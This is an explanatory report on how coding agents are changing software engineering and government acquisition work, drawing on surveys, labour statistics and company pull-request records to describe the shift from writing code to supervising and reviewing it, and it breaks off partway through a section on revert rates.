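# Supervising and auditing AI-built software: how engineering and acquisition jobs change, and the skills they need

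## The jobs, the workflow and the terms

AI-built software is software that an AI system has coded entirely or in large part. Supervising it means telling the AI system what to build, following its work and deciding whether to use the result. Auditing it means checking afterwards, from outside the project, whether the software and the decisions about it were sound. Engineers and government buyers have always done some supervising and auditing, but they now do more because of coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write, run and revise code over many steps without a person typing it.

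At the companies that went first, the change took about three years. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the stages there. Until 2023, its staff wrote code and documents themselves. Then they began asking chatbots for short pieces of code and pasting the answers into a text editor. In 2025 and 2026, coding agents started writing and editing whole files, and agents now run code and hand hours of work to other agents. Most employers are probably some way behind.

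### One change to one program

In a hypothetical case, a government agency's program for paying suppliers has just paid the same invoice twice. Someone has to change the program so that it rejects duplicates.

A product manager, or whoever speaks for the program's users, first writes the requirement, which describes what should change. Suppose the program should refuse an invoice if the agency has already paid that supplier for one with the same number. A software engineer, whose job is to design, write and maintain the program, reads the existing code to work out where the check belongs. The engineer notices that some suppliers restart their numbering every January, so two valid invoices can share a number. After asking the product manager about this, the engineer writes the check so that it also compares the year.

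Next the engineer writes tests, which are small programs that run the new code on cases where the right answer is known. One test submits a true duplicate, which the code should refuse. Another submits a January invoice, which the code should pay. The engineer also runs the older tests to see whether the change has broken anything else. Some organisations employ separate testers, who use the program as a customer or clerk would and look for cases the engineer missed.

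The engineer then opens a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base, and explains it in a note. In code review, someone other than the author examines the pull request before it goes into the code base. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual exchange, in which reviewers read and comment on the changed lines, the author answers and revises, and the reviewers accept the change, reject it or wait for another round. Besides catching defects, review spreads knowledge of the code through the team and gives several people a sense of owning it.

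After approval, someone merges the change into the shared code and later releases it to users. A careful team releases it to a few users first and keeps the old version ready to restore. If everyone has done the job properly, at least two people, its author and its reviewer, understand the change by then.

When a coding agent does the same job, the product manager still writes the requirement. The engineer turns it into an instruction, decides which parts of the code base the agent may touch, and starts the run. The agent searches the code, writes the check, writes the tests, runs them, fixes what fails and opens a pull request with a description. The code may then go through automated review, meaning review by a program or an AI model. The agent built by GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is stored, checks its own changes this way before a person sees them, according to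 Plushcap (2026), a site that summarises company blogs. People then review, merge and release the code much as before.

The agent may find the problem with the January invoices in the payment records. If it doesn't, the code will reject valid invoices every January, and every test will pass because the agent wrote the tests from the same interpretation of the requirement. A human author can make the same mistake, but will have spent an afternoon working in the payment code, whereas the engineer who delegated the job may not have. The engineer's effort now goes into writing the instruction and reviewing the code, which some researchers have begun to call "supervisory engineering work". If the review is superficial, there may be nobody who understands the change.

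Organisations disagree about how much of the code people should read. Newman and colleagues report that OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, and Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, both require a human to review every pull request. They contrast these with the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of the code. Reviewers' time is part of the dispute because agents have already made review a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found this bottleneck across 718 firms.

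### One government purchase

Governments buy much of their software, and a purchase involves more people than a pull request does. Acquisition is the government work of defining needs and then buying, testing and accepting systems. The program manager is responsible for delivering a working system within budget, and starts by agreeing on the requirement with the people who will use the system. The contracting officer, who has legal authority to sign and administer government contracts, issues a solicitation, which describes what the government wants and how it will judge companies' offers.

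Companies bid, and evaluators score the bids against the published criteria. They record their reasons, partly because a losing bidder can challenge the decision. The contracting officer then signs a contract with the winner, a step called the award. The winner's engineers build the system. Testers from the company and the government check whether it meets the contract and whether its users can do their work with it. The last step is acceptance, the government's formal acknowledgement that the delivery conforms to the contract. Acceptance is hard to take back, unlike a bad merge, which a software team can often undo in minutes. Under the usual US terms for supplies, the government can reopen acceptance for little besides a hidden defect, fraud or a gross mistake.

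The US defence department has had a faster route for acquiring software, the Software Acquisition Pathway, since 2020. *Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness* (O'Hearn, Smith and Creel, 2026) explains how it works and where programs go wrong with it. A program enters planning with a signed decision memorandum and a draft statement of the capability it needs. A user agreement ties the developers to the people who will use the software. The program then has a year from first committing development money to show that the software is viable in operational use.

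O'Hearn, Smith and Creel list several supervision problems that don't depend on AI. Some teams paste an old, over-detailed requirements document into the new template. Others leave out needs such as reliability and testability, which the system's designers have to know from the start. Program teams often learn of a delay or a cost overrun too late to act, because the developers' metrics didn't show the risk. An official who has to judge an agent's output will find it harder if the requirements are over-detailed or incomplete.

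AI can be involved in a government purchase in two ways. An official may use a model to draft the requirement or summarise the bids, and must then check the output. Coding agents may also have written the software being bought, in which case the government's testers could be the first people to closely examine how it behaves.

### Who does the work, who supervises and who audits

An executor produces the code or document, with or without AI help. A supervisor sets an AI agent's task, follows its work, and corrects, accepts or rejects the result. An auditor, who is independent of the work, uses records or samples to check afterwards whether the output and its supervision were sound.

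These roles don't correspond exactly to job titles. The engineer in the invoice case is an executor when writing the check by hand and a supervisor when an agent writes it. A colleague who reviews the agent's pull request helps supervise, because they make their decision before the merge. A contracting officer who approves an AI-drafted solicitation is also a supervisor.

Supervisors and auditors differ in timing and independence. A supervisor works while errors can still be stopped, but usually belongs to the team that wants the work finished. An auditor has no stake in the delivery and examines the work afterwards. In the invoice case, an auditor might sample fifty merged changes from the past six months, read the code alongside the review comments, and judge whether the approvals were justified. This is too late to prevent errors that have already reached users, but it can reveal that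 reviewers have been approving changes in thirty seconds, which they are unlikely to report themselves.

A human in the loop must approve each output before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches a running system and can step in. Neither term implies that the person looks carefully. Real work often mixes the two. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relays an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer was in the loop for the deployment and at most on the loop for everything before it. Being on the loop gets harder as the number of agents grows. The Rundown AI reports that at the busiest moment of an average day, over two thirds of OpenAI's researchers have four or more agents working at once.

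### Measuring the checker

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 pull requests, 20 of which contain one real error each. The reviewer objects to 25 of the 200, 15 with an error and 10 without. The detection rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer finds, in this case 15 out of 20, or 75%. A false alarm is an objection to something that was fine. The reviewer raises 10 false alarms on the 180 pull requests without errors, a rate of about 6%. The other five errors are escaped defects, which pass review and reach the merged code or, in a purchase, the final decision.

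The number of escaped defects depends on volume as well as on skill:

escaped defects = changes × share containing an error × (1 − detection rate)

With the figures above, 200 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 5 errors escape. If agents double the number of changes and the other two rates stay the same, ten errors escape. To get back to five, the team must halve the error share or raise the detection rate from 75% to 87.5%. So more bad code can reach users even if agents make errors no more often than people do and reviewers catch the same share as before.

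False alarms also take time, since someone has to investigate them. A reviewer who objects to everything will have a perfect detection rate but be useless. In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors there were to find, so researchers plant errors and count how many of them reviewers catch.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output because it came from a machine, or to miss a problem because the machine missed it. Psychologists call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission by approving a duplicate check that compares the wrong field because the agent described it confidently. Overlooking the January invoices because the agent never mentioned them would be an error of omission. Errors of omission seem harder to guard against, since there is no faulty line on the screen. Tired reviewers also miss errors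 in their colleagues' code, so a missed error isn't by itself evidence of automation bias. To show the bias, a researcher needs a comparison, such as how often people catch the same error without a machine's answer.

AI literacy is the knowledge a person needs to use an AI system, judge its output and recognise its limits. Deskilling means losing an ability through lack of practice, or never acquiring it. An engineer who stops writing payment code may in time get worse at reading it, and a new engineer may never learn to read it.

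### How much code AI writes

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval. The figure had been 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The article also cites a Sonar survey in which 1,149 people who write code or manage developers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. Pichai's figure covers one unusually well-equipped company, and Sonar's relies on respondents' memories and includes code that AI only helped with.

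GitHub's data covers many employers but counts pull requests rather than lines of code. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports from this data that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. That was 110 million pull requests, about six times as many as agents drafted in March.

The share looks much smaller in the open-source code that other software relies on most. AI World (2026) mapped contributions to a million critical repositories and found that the share naming an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Part of the gap arises because the figures cover different dates. Part may arise because this method misses developers who use an agent without crediting it. The maintainers of critical code may also be slower to accept agents' work.

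The volume of code has risen along with AI's share of it. Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. That figure shows how much more code there is to check, but it is a poor measure of productivity because the extra code may not accomplish proportionally more.

### How far agents can work alone

AI can write a large share of the code while people steer every step. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a stricter measure, the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of that work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

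The most detailed figures on unaided work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). OpenAI looked at tasks that its researchers had handed to coding agents and estimated how often the agents finished without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
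|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of task mattered at least as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at an estimated 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Writing serving code is probably closer to what most software engineers do.

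The rise since March is steep, but OpenAI cautioned that some of it may come from its researchers changing what they delegate. Anyone who learns which jobs agents can manage will see the success rate go up without any change in the agents. The hours are estimates of human effort on real requests inside one company, and they aren't interchangeable with the hours in public tests of AI ability. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, a two-hour task is one that a skilled newcomer with little or no background on the project could finish in two hours. METR, an independent evaluator, deliberately makes its tasks self-contained, while most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code, as the January invoices did.

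Agents now finish 46% of these tasks without help, which is too many for it to make sense to do them all by hand. They fail or need help on the rest, and a person has to check the results to tell which tasks succeeded. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* post (September 2026) reports that people had also intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that ended well in the preceding six months.

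People can also inspect only a limited amount of agent work. By October, OpenAI's agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI. A researcher who did nothing but review for eight hours would have about ten minutes to inspect each hour of agent work. Much of that running time is surely waiting, retrying and other activity that nobody needs to read, but someone still has to decide which parts to inspect.

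## What surveys and employment figures say about changing jobs

Across surveys, engineers who use AI report writing less code than before and putting more of their effort into judging code, though these reports rest on their impressions of their own work. US employment figures are harder to interpret. Hiring of new graduates and of white-collar workers generally is weak, but researchers disagree about how much of this AI has caused.

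### Less writing, more checking

In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) proposed the term "supervisory engineering work" for the effort of directing an AI system, evaluating its output and correcting its errors. They surveyed professional engineers who already used AI assistants, recruiting mainly through their own professional networks. In October 2024, 158 eligible engineers responded, and in April 2025, 101 did, including 95 who had also responded in October. Participants came from 28 countries, but 41% of the first group lived in New Zealand, where Vella and Blincoe work.

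The engineers rated how AI changed the time they spent on each of six tasks, from 1 (much less) through 3 (about the same) to 5 (much more). By April 2025, 82% reported spending less time writing code and 2% reported spending more. Reviewing code was the only task with an average rating above 3, at 3.15.

Vella and Blincoe then grouped designing, writing and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) as creation, and reviewing, testing and debugging as verification. Among the 88 engineers with data from both dates, the average for verification went from 0.26 points above the average for creation to 0.53 points above it. That change was statistically significant, although no single task changed significantly.

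The average rating for verification in April 2025 was 2.92, slightly below "about the same", so these engineers didn't think AI had made them spend more time verifying. They thought it had reduced their creation time more than their verification time. Vella and Blincoe suggest that some of the saved time went into directing and correcting the AI, which engineers described in their written answers. The study can't show how much time directing AI took, because it wasn't one of the six rated tasks.

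The tools have also changed. Most of these engineers used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT when coding agents were new or didn't exist. In *Fragments*, the software developer and author Fowler (2026) points out that the data end before a large improvement in the models, and suspects that this improvement has sped up the move to supervision. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which fits that guess.

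*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes similar changes among the company's own staff. Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Some may have taken this to mean no checking, and others to mean light checking.

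The interviews help explain why staff used Claude heavily but delegated so little to it. Staff handed over work that was dull, unimportant or easy to check, and kept most design decisions. Some spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or work out what the code did. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have recognised the problem.

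These answers describe Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 and are now out of date. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase. It also cites a newer poll of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced roughly four times as much output. The poll doesn't update the delegation figure, since someone can produce four times as much while checking all of it.

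Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduced a much broader survey of Claude users, which about 9,700 people answered. According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, around 33% thought AI could handle 30–60% of their tasks, 14% put the figure at 60–90%, and 4% thought it could do their whole job. The headline overstates these results, in which about half of users said AI could handle at least 30% of their work. The answers are also opinions about what AI could do, from people who have chosen to use it. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026 is probably the closest successor to the old delegation question, although people still supervised that work.

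### What reviewers now look for

In the summer of 2026, when coding agents were already in wide use, Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at one large multinational software company. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft. The team chose most interviewees for having commented on more pull requests than almost anyone else in two large repositories. For the survey, it emailed a random sample of people who had commented on at least one pull request in the previous six weeks. The median respondent spent 6–10 hours a week on review.

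In the survey, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted toward "higher-level concerns", such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. This result comes from 322 people who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding. Each person in the survey saw only some of the questions.

The interviews suggest two different reasons for the shift. Some developers trusted AI tools to catch small faults, which left them free to think about design. Others had too much code to read line by line, or had to spend their time working out what a change was for. The 71% probably includes both groups, since either could lead a reviewer to stop looking for small faults. In the survey, 56% said they now put more effort into verifying that a pull request addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed.

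Respondents also agreed, by 44% to 20%, that authors discuss design with them less in advance than they used to. An author can now ask an agent for a working version before talking to anyone, so colleagues may first see the design when they review the finished code. In the invoice case, nobody would ask whether suppliers reuse their numbers until the duplicate check had been built. The reviewer would then have to question the requirement when everyone else thought the job was nearly done.

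Code review has also lost some of its value as teaching. Respondents agreed by 62% to 19% that it feels less like mentoring, and by 50% to 28% that it is less useful for learning new ways to code. One interviewee said that authors simply gave review comments to their agents: "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs." Respondents were closely divided on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. Several interviewees didn't want to automate review fully because it was how they learned what was happening in the product.

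### The burden on reviewers

More than half of respondents (56%) said that keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, while 22% said it had become easier. Newman and colleagues also asked how often reviewers met particular problems, and whether these had become more or less common:

| Problem | Met it at least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
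|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| Author could not explain or justify the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| Same kinds of mistakes appeared across pull requests | 23% | 24% | 32% |

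Agents write a description for every pull request, which many human authors never did, and reviewers now complain less about missing context. But a good description no longer shows that the author understands the code. Reviewers used to adjust their scrutiny to the author's record and seniority. One interviewee said that every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's work, because reviewers cannot know how much attention the author gave it.

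The interviewees were more negative than the survey respondents. They complained that the same mistakes kept coming back and that code authors ignored their comments, whereas the survey found both problems becoming less common. This may be because Newman and colleagues picked interviewees with heavy review loads, some of whom worked in old codebases that AI handles badly. If so, a company-wide average could look tolerable while the people who review the most are struggling.

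Other reviewers describe similar pressure. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. They recruited many of them through open-source projects, including projects known to receive pull requests from coding agents. Since such pull requests became common, 77.8% of respondents had seen an increase in the number they had to review, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

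Rahman and colleagues also asked respondents how likely they would be to accept various code changes without further explanation if the changes had passed the automated tests. Respondents answered once for changes written by people and once for changes written by AI. For a refactoring that was supposed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, 52.3% were "likely" or "very likely" to accept human code, compared with 19.7% for AI code. For simple cleanup, the share fell from 86.2% to 73.6%. Few would accept security-sensitive code without further explanation, whether it was written by people (8.4%) or AI (5.4%).

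The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than measured, because the question about AI always came second and its wording mentioned additional human explanation, which may have prompted people to demand it. Still, some extra wariness about tests that pass is reasonable, as the January invoices showed.

The respondents mostly wanted a person to prepare AI-written code and take responsibility for it, rather than a ban. Before starting a detailed review of an AI-written pull request, 66.5% required the tests to pass, 56.9% looked for a clear description or statement of intent, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. About 65% were more likely to postpone or skip a review if the description was vague or generic. Rahman and colleagues call the missing explanation, testing and ownership "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to supply whatever the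 author left out.

This partly answers the question in the paper's title. When a developer sends an agent's work to a colleague without checking it, the time the developer saves becomes extra work for the colleague. The colleague has to do the first check, which was the developer's job, without having written the instruction or watched the agent run.

### What reviewers find helpful

The obvious response to AI writing more code is to use AI to review code too. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, about 82% of people had used AI to review code. Of those who answered a question about its effects, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviewing and 68% thought it had made them faster.

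Yet Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much people used or encountered AI review, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up with the workload. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, but the association was weak, at 0.16 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The result counts against the idea that a company can solve its review problem just by switching on an AI reviewer, but it doesn't show that the tools fail. The people with the longest queues may have turned to AI first, and they might be doing even worse without it. Only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, which leaves few people for comparison.

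Respondents also saw problems with the tools. Of those surveyed, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried just as often that their own review had been insufficient after they relied on AI. Developers had found ways to make the tools more accurate, such as running several passes or giving them the team's review rules, but they offered no strategy that helped with overreliance.

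Newman and colleagues also asked respondents to choose the two most helpful changes to how their teams organised review. The leading choices were:

- expecting authors to review their own pull requests before submitting them, by hand or with an AI tool (27%)
- giving reviewers more context on what the author intended and decided (26%)
- writing down the unwritten knowledge about the codebase (19%)
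- having management encourage or reward review (16%)
- requiring a pull request to be ready before anyone asks for review (15%)

Self-review, context on intent and readiness all put work back on the author. This makes sense because the person who instructed the agent knows what the change was for and can check it with the least effort. Only 12% had used or seen review training or sessions for sharing knowledge and tools, but 10% put them in their top two. By contrast, 22% had used or seen meetings and messages about review culture, but only 3% put them in their top two.

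These are votes for strategies, and nobody measured whether the strategies let fewer defects through. Reviewers can also favor a strategy because it moves work onto someone else, although that may be what is needed here.

Practitioners disagree about whether AI makes code review better or worse. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads. They used a language model to filter these and label the claims in a sample of 3,100, then built a theory of 26 factors and 67 relationships from the labels. They argue that a coding agent can raise or lower software quality, depending on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises review. That would explain why similar tools seem to help some teams and overwhelm others.

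The number in the title is a count of documents, not of people polled. Agarwal and colleagues warn that enthusiasts and vendors write a disproportionate share of these documents, that AI may have written some, and that what people write about review isn't necessarily what they do. The study is useful as a list of explanations to test, but it can't show which are right or how common each problem is.

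### What people miss about their own work

Newman and colleagues emailed 28,130 people, of whom about 9% gave usable answers and 6% finished the survey. The 71% figure could be off by about five points either way through chance alone, but who chose to reply matters more. Developers who are fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to answer, or they may have been too busy. Respondents also had to compare their current work with what they remembered from before AI-assisted coding.

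Vella and Blincoe cite a randomised trial in which developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had cut their time by 20%. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to be careful with any survey that asks developers how AI has affected their speed.

Finding out how carefully people check by asking them is even harder, because they may not notice when they stop checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, eight students and four working professionals, about times when they had accepted AI output without evaluating it carefully.

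Some lapses were deliberate. Participants checked less when little was at stake or they were in a hurry, which is often reasonable. They also checked less after a run of good results. One recalled examining the output at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Checking less is a sensible way to treat a reliable tool until someone gives it a kind of task it can't do.

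Participants noticed other lapses only after something visibly went wrong. One started checking again after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. Participants also described staying busy without evaluating anything, by approving commands or telling the agent to try again until the program ran. A log of such a session would record human involvement throughout, even though the person hadn't evaluated the work.

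Twelve interviews can't show how common this is, and most of the participants weren't professional engineers. But the interviews do suggest why surveys may undercount lapses in review. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 35% of reviewers said that at least half the time their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, but reviewers can report only the lapses they notice. Finding the real share would take experiments or records of actual reviews.

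### Hiring of young developers

If engineers spend less time writing code, employers may need fewer people whose main job is coding. Junior developers are the most likely to be affected, because they have traditionally done the small, well-specified tasks that agents handle best.

The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held up. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by 13% relative to the least exposed occupations.

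Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen got the 13% figure by comparing workers within the same firms. If a company stops hiring because business is bad, this should affect its exposed and unexposed jobs alike, so the comparison removes most of the effect. The remaining difference could still have a cause other than AI if something else hit exposed jobs in particular, such as the technology industry's cutbacks after heavy hiring during the pandemic. The researchers found similar results when they left technology firms out, which makes that explanation less convincing. They suggest that AI can replace knowledge learned from textbooks more easily than knowledge gained on the job, and that young workers have mostly textbook knowledge.

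Newer figures on graduates show a similar pattern. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points for the most AI-exposed new graduates and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. A computing graduate who takes a job in a shop reduces the supply of future reviewers as much as one who is unemployed, though neither figure covers software graduates alone.

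### The missing white-collar jobs

In a November 2026 report, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*, Axios). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to employers hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

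If agents were taking over entry-level work, we would expect hiring to slow. Employers can leave a post empty far more easily than they can dismiss someone, and layoff counts don't include the person who would have filled it. But employers also hire less when interest rates rise or when they have recently hired too many people.

AI probably didn't start the decline in white-collar employment, which began in the spring of 2023. Claude Code didn't appear until February 2025, and the chatbots available in 2023 are unlikely to have already replaced much professional work. High interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom fit the timing better. AI may have kept hiring low since then or deepened the decline, but the national total doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

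The 1.5 million gap is the difference between actual employment and a projected trend, so its size also depends on the base period used for the projection. White-collar work includes accountants, recruiters and many others, so the figure may be a poor guide to employment among software engineers.

### Evidence against large job losses

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, detected no effect of AI use on employment. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people asked Claude to do to measure AI use, and checked whether employment and wages changed more after 2023 in the occupations with the heaviest AI use than in the others. Real wage growth in the heavy-use occupations declined by 6.7%. Most of this decline was among the lowest earners, and the top earners showed no significant effect. Many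 software developers are among the better paid, so the wage result may not apply to them.

This result and the payroll evidence could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people, 80 of them under 26, and employers cut the young group by 20%. That removes 16 jobs, or 1.6% of the total, which a study of whole occupations could easily miss. If employers also kept a few extra experienced workers, the total might not change at all. Edlich and Slok's result is therefore good evidence against large losses across exposed occupations by 2025, but much weaker evidence about beginners. It also comes too early to capture most of the growth in coding agents during 2026.

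In January 2026, Anthropic's economists took a similarly calm view, concluding that AI was changing how people work rather than whether they work, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). They found that 49% of jobs could use AI in at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in early 2025. Their evidence was a set of conversations with Claude. Because these come from people who are using Claude, they can show which tasks people hand over, but not how many others an employer decided not to hire.

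AI has probably made it harder for young people to get a first job in software, but it is much less certain that AI has reduced the total number of software jobs.

### Whether supervisor and auditor posts are growing

These employment studies count people by age, degree or occupation, and none counts supervisors or auditors of AI-built software. The evidence that executor posts are shrinking is therefore also indirect. It comes mostly from a fall in the hiring of beginners, who would have started as executors and in many cases become supervisors later.

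*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, found that demand for "AI fluency" in job advertisements had grown elevenfold since 2022, and demand for adaptability fivefold. The AI figure presumably started from a very low level, because few employers asked for such skills before ChatGPT. A request for AI fluency could as easily mean drafting emails with a chatbot as judging an agent's code. The increase therefore shows that employers want people who can use AI, but not how many want people to check its work.

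Official statistics may be slow to show how these jobs are changing. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up* explains that standard labour data can struggle to capture jobs that emerge from new technologies. Supervision is harder still to capture because so much of it happens inside existing jobs. In Newman and colleagues' survey, about 90% of the respondents who gave their job discipline were in the category "Software Engineer". Most respondents said their reviewing had changed, but a payroll database would not have recorded this.

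Supervision could therefore grow much more common without creating any new positions. Auditing should be easier to count, because an auditor's independence usually requires a separate position or contract. To track supervision, researchers would need to ask workers how they divide their hours, or read the duties in job advertisements instead of the titles. They would also need to include government buyers, because the surveys of changing work described here asked software developers and AI users, and none set out to study contracting officers or program managers.

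## What company and open-source records show about code review

Code-hosting sites record who opened each pull request, who reviewed it, whether anyone commented and how long it waited, so their records can reveal lapses that reviewers don't notice and therefore can't report. The most detailed company records come from a firm where output per developer doubled in about a year. Human review there didn't keep up, but the usual signs of bad code stayed level.

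### A firm that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company didn't limit use of its AI coding tools and already had many AI enthusiasts, so it is closer to a best case than a typical one.

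The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

To estimate how much of the rise came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record, because early adopters were already far more productive than non-users. Suppose a developer opened 20 pull requests a month before starting to use AI and 30 a month afterwards, a rise of 50%. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, perhaps because of a busy season or pressure from the new target. So the researchers also looked at the developer's colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. If those colleagues went from 20 to 24, a rise of 20%, the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25, or a 25% gain.

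This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, assumes that without AI, the developer would have followed the same path as those colleagues. The two groups moved together before adoption, which supports the assumption. It would still fail if people changed their working habits in the same month they started using AI.

By this method, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, reaching roughly 1.5 times the earlier level by April 2026. The rest of the doubling affected AI users and non-users at the same time, and He and colleagues can't say how much of it AI caused. Two stricter versions of the analysis gave smaller, less certain effects.

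People don't seem to have responded to the public target by splitting one change into several pull requests, the easiest way to game it. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and tiny ones became less common. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Reviewers had more pull requests to read and more code in each, though none of this shows that the added code was useful.

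### Who reviewed the extra code

The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because the number of active developers rose too. The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. Most of the extra reviewing went to AI tools:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
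| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Automated review overtook human review within months of the target. The number of pull requests also grew, with 310 in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. At the rates in the table, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review at all rose from 11 to about 99.

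People at the company commented more in total only because there were more of them. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention.

Reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient towards AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After June 2025, the AI-labelled ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge. They were just as likely to receive a human review. Review did decline, however, across the company as a whole.

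Waiting times followed a similar pattern. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and around 73 hours in 2026. The figure for all pull requests recovered better because fewer of them went through human review. Late in the study, the company began letting some changes through on AI review and automatic approval, which allowed it to keep pace even though its human reviewers never got faster.

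### What flat reverts can mean

If thinner review were letting more bad code through, we would expect the company to undo or repair more of it. But the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier pull requests, fell slightly, and it didn't rise for developers who adopted AI.

He and colleagues also checked for follow-up fixes. Within a week after an AI-labelled pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely than after other pull requests to open a bug fix in the same repository, and 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. These authors were busier in general, and the small difference between the two figures could easily be chance.

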